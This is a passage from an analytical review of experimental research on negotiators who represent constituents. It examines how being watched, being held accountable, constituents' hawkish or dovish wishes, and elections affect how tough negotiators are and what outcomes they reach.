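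The review scores each result as positive (1), negative (−1) or no effect (0) and averages the scores, so it does not update Druckman's r. If two experiments find a positive effect and one finds nothing, the average is .67, however large the effects are. This average measures how consistently an effect appears, and it can mislead when studies are small. Under the usual test of significance, Klimoski's r of .16 would count as 1, while Benton's r of .26 would count as 0 because he had fewer participants.

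The selection of negotiation experiments also differs. The review includes Gruder, Klimoski, Klimoski and Ash, Gelfand and Realo, and Mosterd and Rutte. It omits Benton, O'Connor, and Roloff and Campion, whose experiment is among the most direct tests of whether accountability causes deadlock. It also omits Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, whose experiment shows the clearest reversal in Druckman's sample. The reviewers found articles mainly by searching for the words "accountability" and "experiment", which can miss studies that describe the same situation in other terms.

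Anyone who wants to pool the negotiation studies again could start from the searchable database of effects on the CPA-project's *Research resources* page and add the missing experiments. A later narrative review, *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, concentrates instead on who the constituents are and what they want. Its main finding is that hawkish constituents influence representatives more than dovish ones do. That may be one reason experiments on accountability so often find toughness, since the most competitive members of a divided group may have the most influence on its negotiator.

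## Is being watched the same as being answerable?

Druckman's 1993 averages for the effect of an audience (.28) and of representing a group (.24) are so close that both could reflect the same pressure. Outside the laboratory the two usually come together, since constituents who can watch their representative can usually also hold her accountable. But union members can sit in on the talks without having any say over what happens to their negotiator, or stay away and question her about the contract a month later. A negotiator can therefore be watched, answerable, both or neither.

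| | Constituents judge her afterwards | Constituents do not judge her |
|---|---|---|
| **They watch the talks** | Members listen to the talks and later vote on whether she keeps her post | Members listen, but she retires the next day whatever happens |
| **They do not watch** | Members see only the signed contract, and then vote | Nobody listens, and nobody learns who agreed to what |

Most of the early experiments on accountability belong in the bottom row. In the experiments by Klimoski, Gruder and Benton, the constituents were not watching in either condition. The same is true of the advertising exercise in which students wrote an essay for a "manager" who had not heard the talks.

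Other experiments changed watching and judging at the same time. In a 1975 experiment by Druckman and Rozelle, people argued for a position they disagreed with. Some did so in private, and others in front of teammates who then gave feedback on their performance. The Dutch coalition game also combined the two, with viewers who watched, advised and handed out red cards. Both experiments compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, so they cannot show whether the watching or the judging made the difference.

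The hardest situation to create is one in which negotiators are watched but not answerable, because people who watch a negotiation form an opinion of it, and the negotiator knows they will. Experimenters who study surveillance therefore usually vary only whether constituents watch. This isolates the effect of watching as long as representatives in both groups expect to be judged in the same way afterwards.

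### What happens when constituents watch

Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979), in *Looking Tough*, compared negotiators whose constituents watched them with negotiators whose constituents could not see them. Those being watched made more threats, committed more often to fixed positions and used more persuasive arguments. They also earned less, both individually and jointly with the other side.

The lower joint outcome means that some of the available points went to neither side, either because talks failed or because pairs settled without finding a good trade. The watched negotiators therefore did not simply bargain harder and take points from the other side.

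The tactics may explain the loss. A union official who hears "we will not go above 3 per cent" learns where the employer stands on pay, but not whether the employer cares more about pay or about the shift system, so she cannot tell which trade to propose. The experiment is direct evidence that surveillance increased these tactics and lowered outcomes. It is reasonable to infer that the tactics caused the lower outcomes, though negotiators who feel tense in front of an audience might both threaten more and think less clearly about trades.

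In *Gender Effects in Negotiation*, Pruitt, Carnevale, Forcey and Van Slyck (1986) again studied surveillance and compared how men and women responded to it. Watched negotiators yielded less overall, an effect Druckman puts at .29 on one measure and .28 on another. But men and women seem to have reacted differently. In *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's career, Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues report that men relied on contentious tactics under surveillance, while women were more contentious than men when nobody was watching. They credit this finding to a 1986 paper by Carnevale and Lawler, but that experiment varied time pressure and the negotiators' orientation, so the finding probably belongs to Pruitt and colleagues.

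An overall average can hide a large difference of this sort. If half of the pairs were men and surveillance had no effect on the women, an overall r of .28 would correspond to about .50 among the men. If surveillance made the women more conciliatory, the effect on the men would have to be even larger.

If being watched simply made people tense, it would probably affect men and women in much the same way. Perhaps negotiators act as they think their audience expects, and the students of the 1980s thought an audience expected men to be tough. Or the men may simply have started out less contentious and had more room to become contentious.

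Organ (1971), in *Some Variables Affecting Boundary Role Behavior*, varied whether constituents watched and whether they recommended competing or cooperating. Watching had an effect of .27 on yielding, compared with .66 for the recommendation. Squaring these figures shows that watching accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in yielding and the recommendation for about 44 per cent.

Since both effects come from one experiment, this comparison is fairer than one between averages from different laboratories. It still depends on how strongly Organ applied each pressure. Negotiators may forget a silent observer more easily than they can ignore an instruction from a superior. We also cannot tell from the two figures whether negotiators followed the recommendation more closely when they were watched. If they did, watching would make people tougher or softer depending on what constituents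 had asked for.

### Who could see whom in 1981?

None of these experiments covers all four combinations of being watched and being accountable. *Looking and Competing* (1981), by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, seems to, because it varied accountability and "visual access" independently. Druckman lists the experiment under visibility and describes the comparison as one between negotiations with and without "teammates' visual access". If that description is right, teammates watched some of the accountable representatives and some of the unaccountable ones.

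Putnam and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way, writing that being watched made negotiators bargain less cooperatively even when their constituents did not hold them accountable for the settlement. This would be direct evidence that an audience can make negotiators tougher without judging them.

But the experiment varied whether the two negotiators could see each other, not whether constituents were watching. Other reviewers describe it correctly. Nadler and Shestowsky, in *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other*, a review of bargaining by e-mail and other media, cite it as evidence that negotiators cooperate less when they can see each other. Swaab and Swaab (2008), in *Sex differences in the effects of visual contact and eye contact*, included it in a meta-analysis limited to experiments that compared negotiators who could see their opponent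 with those who could not.

Putnam and colleagues found that negotiators who could see each other used more threats and arguments and tried harder to raise their own status. The loss of cooperation did not depend on their being accountable to anybody, so the result concerns the effect of seeing the opponent.

Later evidence suggests that the effect of visual contact has causes other than accountability. Swaab and Swaab pooled 12 comparisons covering 418 pairs of negotiators. In the experiments with only men, pairs who could see each other reached agreements about one standard deviation worse than pairs who could not. The effect of visual contact became more favourable as the share of women in an experiment rose. They suggest that men who do not know each other find eye contact uncomfortable because it brings out their competitive intentions, but they did not measure discomfort or competitive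 feeling.

They then ran an experiment with 90 pairs of students, who negotiated by video link. A special camera let some pairs make eye contact, while the others could see each other's faces but not meet each other's eyes. Pairs of women reached better agreements with eye contact, and pairs of men did so without it. The difference was statistically significant only after Swaab and Swaab replaced the scores of pairs who left any issue unsettled with the lowest score from a full agreement, though the pattern was in the same direction before that correction.

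This helps someone deciding whether to negotiate by telephone, but not a union deciding whether its members should sit in on the talks. Correcting the misreading therefore removes what looked like the one direct test in Druckman's sample of whether constituents have an effect when they watch but do not judge.

### What the visibility average measures

The misreading probably also changes Druckman's average for visibility, which is based on only five experiments. The table gives each one's average effect on yielding.

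| Experiment | What the experimenters compared | r |
|---|---|---|
| Brown (1970) | An audience that would evaluate the person, or one that would not | .39 |
| Organ (1971) | Constituents watching or not watching | .27 |
| Druckman and Rozelle (1975) | Teammates watching and giving feedback, or nobody watching | .18 |
| Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer (1981) | The two negotiators able or unable to see each other | .28 |
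| Pruitt and colleagues (1986) | Constituents watching or not watching | .28 |

The average of all five is .28. Leaving out the 1981 experiment gives .28 again, because its own effect was close to the average.

Brown's experiment does not fit the category well either. If the table describes the comparison correctly, both conditions had an audience and Brown varied whether it would evaluate the person, so the experiment tested the effect of being judged rather than watched. Elsewhere in the same paper, Druckman says the comparison was between an audience and no audience, so the classification is uncertain. The participants had to describe embarrassing feelings in front of the audience, with a financial penalty for departing from instructions. Their reluctance may have come from a wish to save face, which differs from refusing to make a concession on behalf of a group.

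Druckman and Rozelle's experiment combined watching with feedback, so it does not isolate the effect of watching. The average of the remaining two experiments, Organ's and the one by Pruitt and colleagues, is also .28.

The figure is therefore the same after every correction, but it rests on much less evidence than it seems to. By Stouffer's method, the two remaining experiments have a combined z score of about 3.5, which chance alone would rarely produce. But three missing studies with no effect would make the result non-significant at the 1 per cent level. Two experiments are also fewer than the four Druckman found for every variable in his analysis. He did not include *Looking Tough*, whose results would support an effect of surveillance, though mainly on tactics and outcomes.

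Being watched and being judged later also seem to have effects of similar size, since the rough estimate for accountability is .26 excluding Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's reversal. But this comparison is across experiments with different tasks and participants, and similar effects can have different causes.

### Why the causes might differ

A representative whose constituents will judge her afterwards needs an agreement she can defend. During the talks she can suggest things that would alarm them, as long as the final agreement looks acceptable. She also has some control over what they learn, because she tells them what happened. If they are in the room, they can judge her on every suggestion, including those that come to nothing.

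Suppose a representative can get 250 points by splitting two issues evenly, or 400 by trading one issue for the other. To find the trade, she has to offer the other side something three times, and the other side turns down the first two offers. Each concession her constituents know about feels to her like a loss of 60 points, while an even split doesn't feel like a loss because it looks fair. If they know about all three concessions, the trade is worth 220 points to her, which is less than the 250 she would get from an even split.

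- If her constituents see only the final agreement, she pays for one concession. The trade is worth 340 points to her, so she looks for it.
- If they hear the whole negotiation, she pays for all three. The trade is worth 220 points, and she does better to settle for the even split.

The two groups of constituents dislike concessions equally and would get the same benefit from the trade. The only difference is that one group hears the offers that failed. If constituents ignored failed offers, watching would do no extra harm.

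On this account, being watched should do the most damage when negotiators need to try out ideas, while being judged later should matter even when they are only arguing over price. The experiments are consistent with this. Surveillance lowered joint outcomes in *Looking Tough*, and Benton's representatives rejected more offers in a distributive task when they expected to be judged.

However, this evidence is indirect, because the studies measured different things. Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton classified what negotiators said, while Benton counted offers and concessions. That difference alone could make it seem that being watched changes how people talk and being judged changes what they accept. Watched negotiators in Organ's experiment also yielded less, so an audience affects more than what people say.

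Druckman's suggestion that representatives are tougher with teammates in the room also comes from comparing different studies. The experiments with teammates present were about how children distribute resources, so they differed from the others in much more than whether teammates were there.

Being watched could even make it easier for a representative to face her members' judgement later. Members who have heard the employer reject three proposals already know why their negotiator accepted the fourth. If they were not there, she has to convince them that she tried. A representative who expects a difficult meeting with her members might therefore settle more readily if they have heard the talks, the opposite of what the calculation above predicts.

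Testing these ideas would require an experiment that separately varies whether constituents watch and whether they judge. If watching has an effect of .28 when constituents also judge and none when they do not, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 93 pairs of negotiators in each of the four conditions, or roughly 370 pairs in all. The 1981 experiment had 60 degrees of freedom, which with four conditions means about 64 pairs. Even if the constituents had been the ones with visual access, it would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting that difference.

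## How much depends on what the constituents want?

In Organ's experiment, constituents influenced their negotiator far more by recommending an approach than by watching. This suggests that accountability makes negotiators do what they think their constituents want. If so, a representative who has to justify a deal becomes tough only when she knows or assumes that her constituents want toughness.

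Suppose a union official would settle for a raise of 3.5 per cent if nobody were going to question her, and she believes that her members want 5. Let *a* be a number from 0 to 1 for how much their judgement weighs with her. She then holds out for

3.5 + a × (5 − 3.5) per cent.

If her accountability, a, is 0.2, she holds out for 3.8 per cent, and if it is 0.8, for 4.7 per cent. If she instead believes her members would take 3 per cent to avoid a strike, the same formula gives 3.4 and 3.1 per cent. More accountability makes her tougher with the first group of members and softer with the second, so the gap between her targets for the two groups widens from 0.4 to 1.6 points.

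The rival account is that a concession is harder to defend than a refusal. If so, accountability would raise the representative's demand in both cases, and the gap between the two demands would stay about the same. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to vary both what the constituents want and how accountable the representative is. Most have varied only one.

### When constituents say nothing

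In *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations*, Benton and Druckman (1974) had 80 pairs of female undergraduates divide rewards in a competitive task. Some bargained only for themselves and others for themselves and a constituent. The experimenters told some representatives that their constituent expected them to win, told others that she expected them to cooperate, and told the rest nothing. Benton and Druckman's 1973 experiment usually gets the credit for showing that representatives without instructions bargain much like those told to compete. But its title is about *salient solutions*, the settlements that stand out as obvious, and the 1974 design is the one that clearly includes a silent constituent.

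Representatives competed more than people who bargained only for themselves. The difference shrank when a constituent pressed at least one of the two representatives to cooperate. It did not shrink when constituents were silent, which is what one would expect if representatives take silence to mean that they should win.

Van Kleef, Steinel and colleagues (2006), in *Group Member Prototypicality and Intergroup Negotiation*, also take the 1974 experiment as evidence that representatives typically assume their constituents favour a tough approach. That assumption may vary by culture, and students in the early 1970s may have had their own idea of a representative's role.

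In 1992, Enzle, Harvey and Wright proposed social responsibility, the feeling that someone who acts for another person ought to look after that person's interests, as an alternative to an unspoken obligation to compete. The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as toughness helps the constituent. They differ when holding out would lose a good trade, because a representative who feels obliged to compete would still hold out, while one who feels responsible for her constituent's welfare would take the trade. Adelberg and Batson found that accountable participants chose the rule that would please people over the rule that would help them, which suggests that having to answer to others can weaken the sense of responsibility.

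Van Kleef and colleagues tested which negotiators assume that their group wants toughness and act on it. They gave 114 students at the University of Queensland a fake personality test, then told some that they were typical members of their group and the others that one or two different answers would have put them in the rival group. Each student then negotiated for the group over how many points each team would earn for three advertising posters. The opponent was a computer program that conceded slowly over six rounds.

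The experimenters told the accountable students that their group would watch on screen and that they could explain themselves afterwards. The others learned that their group would be filling in questionnaires. Nobody told the students what the group wanted.

Accountable students who barely belonged to their group sent more competitive messages and fewer cooperative ones than accountable students who were typical members. Without accountability, the two kinds of member did not differ. Average demands were similar in all four conditions, ranging from 524 to 557 points out of a possible 760. The F ratio for accountability was below 1, which corresponds to an r of less than .10 by Druckman's formula.

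Tough talk may have been enough for the students' purposes. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that a message such as "take it or leave it" impresses the group at little risk, whereas a high demand can end the talks. In their second experiment, with 110 students who were all accountable, marginal members demanded more than typical ones, but only after the experimenters had given them a reason to admire their group by telling them it was unusually creative.

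If these students were trying to please their group, they should be gentler when the group values gentleness. Steinel, Van Kleef and colleagues (2010), in *How intragroup dynamics affect behavior in intergroup conflict*, tested this with 107 people by varying the group's norm. Typical members behaved more cooperatively when the norm prescribed cooperation. The experimenters expected marginal members to follow the norm only if they had a strong need to belong.

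Constituents can also convey what they want without saying it. Van Kleef and colleagues cite four studies from the 1970s in which negotiators who felt that their constituents distrusted them made tougher demands and reached fewer agreements. For example, a union official may not have been told what pay rise to seek, but if her members suspect her of being too friendly with the employer, she can guess that they would object to a concession.

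### Constituents who disagree

Constituents rarely all want the same thing. In a union, for example, some members would strike over half a per cent and others would accept the offer. In *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues, 2009), representatives negotiated as sellers for groups with different mixes of hawks and doves. Across three experiments, a minority of hawks was enough to make representatives competitive, and they were more conciliatory only when every constituent recommended cooperation.

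Steinel and colleagues told some representatives that their group decided unanimously and others that it decided by majority, and the hawks had the same influence under both rules. If representatives were simply counting votes, the rule should have mattered. On a bargaining committee with one hawk and four doves, for example, the hawk can block a deal that needs unanimous approval but not one that needs a majority, so an official has more reason to heed him under unanimity. Representatives who generally care about others' outcomes also responded to the hawks as readily as those who mainly care about their own.

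Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives give more weight to hawkish messages than to dovish ones. If a representative took a position midway between one hawk and four doves, she would be giving the hawk's message four times the weight of each dove's. One reason might be that doves accept a tough deal more readily than hawks accept a soft one. A tough deal still gets doves a good price, even if the talks are less friendly than they hoped, but a soft deal gives hawks neither the price nor the fight they wanted. This reasoning holds only if the two sides reach a deal. The representatives had little chance to learn whether toughness would prevent one, because they faced no real opponent who could be tough in return.

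The status of hawkish constituents can matter more than their number. In *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, Aaldering and De Dreu (2012) varied whether most constituents were hawkish or dovish, and whether the dissenting minority had high or low status. Representatives then negotiated over several issues that offered gains from trade. Representatives achieved more of these gains when the majority was dovish, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. When the hawkish minority had high status, representatives of a dovish majority did no better than those of a hawkish one.

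The two sets of results differ on whether a hawkish minority needs status to have influence. Steinel and colleagues' hawks made sellers competitive without any special standing, but Aaldering and De Dreu's low-status hawks did not spoil the agreements. These are also different outcomes, since a seller can open aggressively and still find a good trade later. *Negotiating as a Group Representative* lists low status among the conditions that weaken hawks' influence, along with an experimenter's prompt that puts representatives in a pro-social frame of mind.

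This may also explain why representatives bargain competitively when their constituents are silent. A representative who has no instructions probably assumes that her constituents disagree about some things. If she imagines some hawks and some doves and gives the hawks more weight, she will bargain competitively even if she doesn't believe that most of her constituents are hawks.

### What hawkish constituents get

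Aaldering and Ten Velden (2018), in *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes*, compared representatives of hawkish and dovish groups in integrative negotiations. Representatives of dovish groups exchanged more information, used fewer contentious tactics and reached an impasse less often. Representatives of hawkish groups demanded more but had lower individual and joint outcomes.

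In that experiment, both negotiators had the same kind of constituents. Four experiments published in 2021 also paired a hawkish group's representative with a dovish group's. In the first two, students played union and management representatives who negotiated a contract by chat. Each read three messages, either all hawkish or all dovish, that supposedly came from four constituents. They could win a €30 bonus if their constituents approved of the agreement.

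Every pair negotiated twice over the same five issues, including salary and health insurance. One negotiation was distributive and the other was integrative. In the integrative one, splitting every issue evenly gave each side 645 points, and the best trade gave each 810.

The table shows the results. The numbers of hawkish and dovish pairs in its first two rows follow from the chi-square tests that the experimenters reported.

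| Who negotiated | Average points in the integrative talks | Integrative talks that failed | Distributive talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with dovish constituents | 673 each | 4 of 47 (9%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| Both with hawkish constituents | 634 each | 13 of 46 (28%) | 17 of 46 (37%) |
| One of each | Hawkish side 764, dovish side 576 | 14 of 110 (13%) | 16 of 110 (15%) |

Hawkish pairs deadlocked about three times as often as dovish pairs in the integrative talks (p = .014), which is an r of about .26 on Druckman's scale. The difference in the distributive talks was in the same direction but not significant (p = .096).

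The experimenters credited pairs who failed to agree with 495 points each, half of the lowest joint outcome agreed on in the first experiment. Excluding those pairs, the average joint outcome was about 1,378 points for the hawkish pairs and 1,379 for the dovish ones. Both groups found only about a quarter of the available gain from trade. Dovish constituents helped their representatives by keeping the talks from failing, but there is no sign in these averages that they led to better deals.

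Aaldering and Ten Velden found better deals among hawkish pairs, so the question remains open. But the hawkish pairs who would have struck the poorest deals may have been the ones who failed to reach agreement, which would make the average deal among the rest look better.

In the mixed pairs, the hawkish side earned 651 points to the cooperative side's 507 in the distributive talks (p = .002), and 764 to 576 in the integrative ones (p = .053, or .022 without the failed talks). Benton and Druckman had found that one cooperative constituent was enough to make a pair less competitive, but the calmer talks seem to leave that constituent with the worse deal.

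The constituents therefore face a *prisoner's dilemma*: each group does better by being hawkish whatever the other side does, but two hawkish groups each get less than two dovish ones. Against a dovish group, a hawkish group gets 764 points and a dovish one gets 673. Against a hawkish group, a hawkish one gets 634 and a dovish one gets 576.

But the dilemma depends on failure being worth 495 points, nearly as much as an even split. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, as in many real disputes, the averages change as follows.

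| | Opponent has dovish constituents | Opponent has hawkish constituents |
|---|---|---|
| **Own constituents are dovish** | 631 | 513 |
| **Own constituents are hawkish** | 701 | 494 |

Being hawkish still brings better results against doves but no longer does against hawks, so the situation resembles the game of chicken that Mosterd and Rutte's negotiators played. The 19-point difference between 513 and 494 is too small to trust, especially since the figures come from two experiments with different students. The change is in the expected direction, though, because hawkish pairs lose the most when failure costs more. A union that cannot afford a strike has more reason to restrain its own hawks than one with a full strike fund.

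In both experiments, half of the pairs knew from the start that they would meet the same opponent again. The experimenters expected this to soften the representatives of hawkish groups, but it had no effect. They later thought that some students might have seen the second round as another chance to exploit the other side.

### Does accountability add toughness of its own?

All the students in these two experiments had constituents and could win the bonus. The results therefore show how much constituents' wishes matter, but not whether being accountable makes any difference beyond that. The other two experiments in the series came closer to answering this question, using a simpler task.

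In the third, 284 people in the United Kingdom imagined that they were lawyers negotiating a licence fee after a patent dispute. The fee could range from $500,000 to $2.5 million in steps of $250,000, and the other side had offered $750,000. Each participant received an email from the client's team of four with either hawkish or dovish instructions. The participants named a counteroffer and the lowest fee they would accept.

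Lawyers with hawkish clients asked for about $1.97 million on average, compared with about $1.63 million for those with dovish clients. The lowest fees they would accept were about $1.46 million and $1.19 million, respectively. These are effects of .36 and .39 on Druckman's scale, larger than his average effect for representing a group.

Some of the emails also mentioned that a successful resolution would make future business with the other company possible. Participants who read this asked for about $190,000 less. Most of the difference came from those with hawkish clients, though the evidence that the two groups reacted differently is weak (p = .069). The prospect of business that the client wanted seems to have lowered demands more than the mere prospect of meeting again. But the clients themselves mentioned the future business, so participants may have read it as one more message about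 what their clients wanted.

The fourth experiment used the patent case again and gave 319 people one of three descriptions of their position. Some read that pleasing the clients would help their firm's reputation and that the clients would complete a satisfaction survey. Others read that pleasing the clients was not so important, that it would affect neither their firm's reputation nor their pay, and that there would be no survey. The rest read nothing on these points. Half of each group had hawkish clients and half had dovish ones, as a test of the two accounts of accountability requires.

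The clients' wishes again had a clear effect. Lawyers with hawkish clients asked for about $310,000 more than those with dovish clients, and their lowest acceptable fee was about $150,000 higher. Accountability had no significant effect on what they asked for (p = .37), but it had a small effect on the lowest fee they would accept.

| What participants read about pleasing the clients | How accountable they felt (1 to 7) | Lowest acceptable fee |
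|---|---|---|
| It matters, and the clients will rate you | 5.50 | $1.30 million |
| Nothing | 5.19 | $1.33 million |
| It does not matter much, and nobody will rate you | 3.84 | $1.21 million |

The overall difference between the three groups fell just short of significance (p = .052). The group that had read nothing set a higher floor than the least accountable group (p = .020). The difference between the most and least accountable groups was less clear (p = .074). Converted to Druckman's scale, these two differences are about .13 and .10, compared with about .21 for the effect of the clients' wishes on the same measure.

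The participants who read nothing felt almost as accountable as those who expected a survey, and they set much the same floor. Acting for a client was apparently enough to make people feel answerable. This fits Druckman's 1994 finding that strong pressure to be accountable had no larger effects than mild pressure. Comparing only these two groups would therefore have shown no effect, even if accountability mattered. The experimenters could lower the feeling only by telling people that their clients' opinion did not count, and even then it fell only to the middle of the scale.

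The experimenters found no sign that the gap between lawyers with hawkish clients and lawyers with dovish ones widened as accountability rose, either in counteroffers (p = .71) or in floors (p = .67). It should have widened if accountability simply made people follow their constituents' wishes. The experiment instead suggests that accountability made lawyers slightly tougher whichever kind of client they had, as the rival account predicts.

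The test was fairly weak. With about 53 people in each of the six conditions, the experiment would have detected a reversal less than half the time if accountability had raised the floor by $85,000 for hawkish clients and lowered it by the same amount for dovish ones. A short description in an online scenario also creates much weaker pressure than Organ's constituents did when they gave their instructions just before the talks. And Ben-Yoav and Pruitt did find a reversal among negotiators who had reason to cooperate.

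Participants who read that pleasing the clients hardly mattered still appear to have followed the clients' instructions about as closely as other participants did. Fear of a bad evaluation cannot explain this. Perhaps they took the instructions as information about what the clients needed and felt a duty to the clients to act on it, which is closer to the sense of responsibility that Enzle, Harvey and Wright had in mind.

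The small effect on the lowest fee negotiators would accept could still matter for deadlock, because a negotiator walks away if she can't get that fee. On these averages, the other company could reach a deal with the least accountable lawyers but not with the most accountable ones if it would pay at most $1.25 million. It could not have predicted this from the lawyers' counteroffers, which were much the same.

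## Do constituents reward the toughness their representatives show?

A representative whose constituents have not told her what they want tends to assume that they want her to win. Experimenters have rarely tested this assumption, because they have studied how representatives behave far more often than how constituents judge them. In the Dutch coalition game, the viewers who judged their players punished them more readily for failed talks than for any agreement.

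### Elections in a climate game

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, gave constituents the power to replace their representatives. They divided each group of 18 German students into six "countries" of three. Each country had €120, and its representative decided how much to pay into a climate account over ten rounds, while all 18 students could see every payment. If the six countries paid in at least €360 in total, the students kept whatever their own country had left. If they fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. A fair share was therefore €60 per country, and the experimenters called any representative who paid less "selfish".

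A computer randomly picked the representatives for the first game. Each country then voted on who would represent it in the second game, and again before the third. In most groups, all three members of a country wrote a pledge before voting, saying how they would decide if elected. For comparison, other students played for themselves with €40 each, in groups of six or 18.

Even in the first game, before anyone had voted, representatives paid less than students who decided for themselves in groups of six (p = .019). Five of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target, compared with nine of the 15 groups of six, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

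Voters then favoured representatives who had paid little. Those they re-elected after the first game had paid significantly less than those they voted out (p = .01). The difference after the second game was in the same direction but not significant. Selfish pledges were also more common among the winners than among all the candidates, but this difference was significant only in the second election. The winners generally kept their promises, and 34 of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election were selfish again in the next game.

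Elections can therefore produce tougher negotiators even if no individual negotiator changes. Most of the accountability experiments don't capture this effect because the experimenters choose the representatives. Fear of the next vote may not make a union official bargain harder, but if members keep replacing soft officials with tough ones, the employer will eventually face a tough one.

The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners*, oversimplifies how students voted. Students who had made selfish pledges gave 71 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates and 10 per cent to fair ones. Those who had made fair pledges gave 79 per cent to fair candidates and 15 per cent to selfish ones. Most voters wanted a representative who thought as they did, much as hawkish and dovish constituents ask for different things. Some students may have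 voted for themselves, since the ballot showed all three pledges. But if everyone had done so, no country would have had a majority, and only 9 per cent of the elections ended without one.

### Did the selfish representatives help their voters?

Selfish representatives earned more for their countries than fair ones, but this follows from the rules. When a group reaches the target, whoever paid least keeps most, and when it fails, everyone faces the same risk. The comparison doesn't show that a country would have done better by replacing a fair representative with a selfish one, because the change could have made the group miss the target.

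Suppose the other five representatives are each about to pay €60, and the sixth is considering paying €48. If the others cover the missing €12, her country keeps €72 instead of €60. If they don't, it has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the €72, worth €7.20 on average. Paying less is worthwhile only if the others are more than about 81 per cent likely to cover the gap.

Milinski and colleagues argue that selfish players make it worthwhile for the others to pay, which they call *extortion*. In their model, an extortioner pays a fixed fraction of what the others paid on average in the previous round. If that fraction is a half, the others do best collectively by paying about €65 each, while the extortioner pays about €33. Their countries then keep about €55 each, and the extortioner's keeps about €87. If the others all stopped paying, they could expect only €12 each.

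At most two of the six countries can do this. If two representatives pay nothing, the other four can still reach the target by paying €90 each, which leaves their countries €30 each. If three pay nothing, the others would have to spend everything they have to reach it, so they would do better to let the group fail.

The table shows how many of the 15 groups in each condition had fair players who fully made up the selfish players' shortfall.

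| Who decided | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, for themselves | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen people, for themselves | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

By the third game, fair representatives made up the shortfall in two-thirds of the groups. This is below the 81 per cent in the example, but the comparison is rough because several representatives usually contributed to the shortfall and all of them could adjust from round to round. Voters who rewarded selfishness were betting that other countries would make up the difference, and the bet improved as fair representatives learned to contribute more.

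Over the three games, groups with representatives contributed less of the target than groups of six individuals (p = .006) and earned less on average. In the later games, they tended to reach the target more often than groups of 18 individuals, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

Milinski and colleagues note that players in the two-person prisoner's dilemma strongly oppose extortion, and they suggest that resisting is easier there because it doesn't put the whole payoff at risk. Becks and Milinski (2019) report in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* that extortion also lasts when the more competitive player receives an extra gain. Re-election could be such a gain for a representative who does better than the others.

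Voters might even deliberately choose a representative tougher than themselves. *Who Represents Whom* (Klumpp, 2006) found, in a model of legislative elections, that voters who care about which policies pass want a representative who prefers less change than they do, as a form of insurance. Those who care about what their representative proposes want one who shares their views. A union whose members would accept a 3.5 per cent raise could similarly gain by electing an official who refuses anything below 4, provided the employer can afford 4. If it can't, the members get a strike most of them didn't want.

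### Judging the offer instead of the result

The climate voters could see what everyone had paid and whether the group had succeeded. Even with this information, constituents may give little weight to the result. Three experiments in *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation* found that constituents gave higher ratings to representatives whose offers matched what the constituents expected from the negotiation, and were more likely to rehire them, whatever the outcome.

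The first experiment used an *ultimatum game*, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the second, the direction of the mismatch made no difference, so an offer could be too tough for the constituents as well as too soft. In the third, constituents kept making the same mistake over time.

In a University of Texas dissertation, *Judgment and decision-making bias in representative negotiation selection and evaluation*, Willard (2016) found that constituents rated highly optimistic representatives above realistic ones even when the optimists failed to deliver. This fits the other result if constituents start with high hopes, because a realist's offer would then fall short of them. The bias appeared even when constituents had not chosen the representative, so they were not just defending their own choice.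 Willard found little or no support for the idea that the bias depended on people's sense of power, sense of control or general optimism.

A simple example shows how much a side could lose from the bias. Two sides are dividing 100 points, and one makes an offer to the other. The other side always accepts an even split, but its chance of accepting falls steadily to zero as the offer drops from 50 points to nothing.

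| Points the representative asks for | Chance of a deal | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 60 | 80% | 48 |
| 70 | 60% | 42 |

Constituents who expect 70 will keep rehiring a representative who asks for 70, although she comes back with nothing four times in ten and gets them 8 points less on average than an even split would. Constituents who expect only 40 reward softness and lose more, because they will keep a representative who gets them 10 points less than an even split every time.

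Ignoring a single result can be sensible, since a good offer may fail because the opponent is stubborn. But the results of many negotiations show whether the offers were good, and constituents who still judge by their first expectations are ignoring that evidence.

### Representatives who are unsure of their place

Representatives have more reason to worry about these judgements if their constituents already doubt them. According to *Multiple Meanings of Trust in Negotiation Theory and Research*, trust between a negotiator and constituents usually means shared loyalty. Van Kleef and colleagues count Wall (1975) among the four studies in which distrusted negotiators bargained harder. They also describe Rabbie and Bekkers' 1978 argument that leaders in unstable positions choose conflict with another group to improve their chances of re-election. Representatives with high status in their group,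 by contrast, may have more room to make concessions.

The marginal members in Van Kleef and colleagues' experiments, who sent tougher messages when their group could watch, seem to have made the same calculation. They also demanded more when the group's approval was worth more to them. Students who had heard that their group was unusually creative demanded 545 points on average, compared with 496 for those who had heard that it was less creative than most (p = .002). Steinel, van Kleef and colleagues (2010) later found that marginal members followed their group's norm only when they had a strong need to belong, and concluded that such members serve the group's interests only when doing so serves their own.

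But Van Kleef and colleagues' experiments tested what representatives believed would please their group. They could not show whether it did, because every student was told they were the representative and there were no real constituents. The students also lost very little by being tough. The experimenters stopped the talks after six rounds, and only six of the 224 students had reached an agreement before the sixth.

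Trust gives a representative more independence, but she does not necessarily use it to make concessions. The Purdue dissertation *Intraorganizational bargaining* describes simulated talks between teachers and a school board in which negotiators whose teams trusted them spoke more for themselves at the table and less for their party. In private meetings with their teams, they were also more likely to defend their own proposals and to encourage the team to aim higher.

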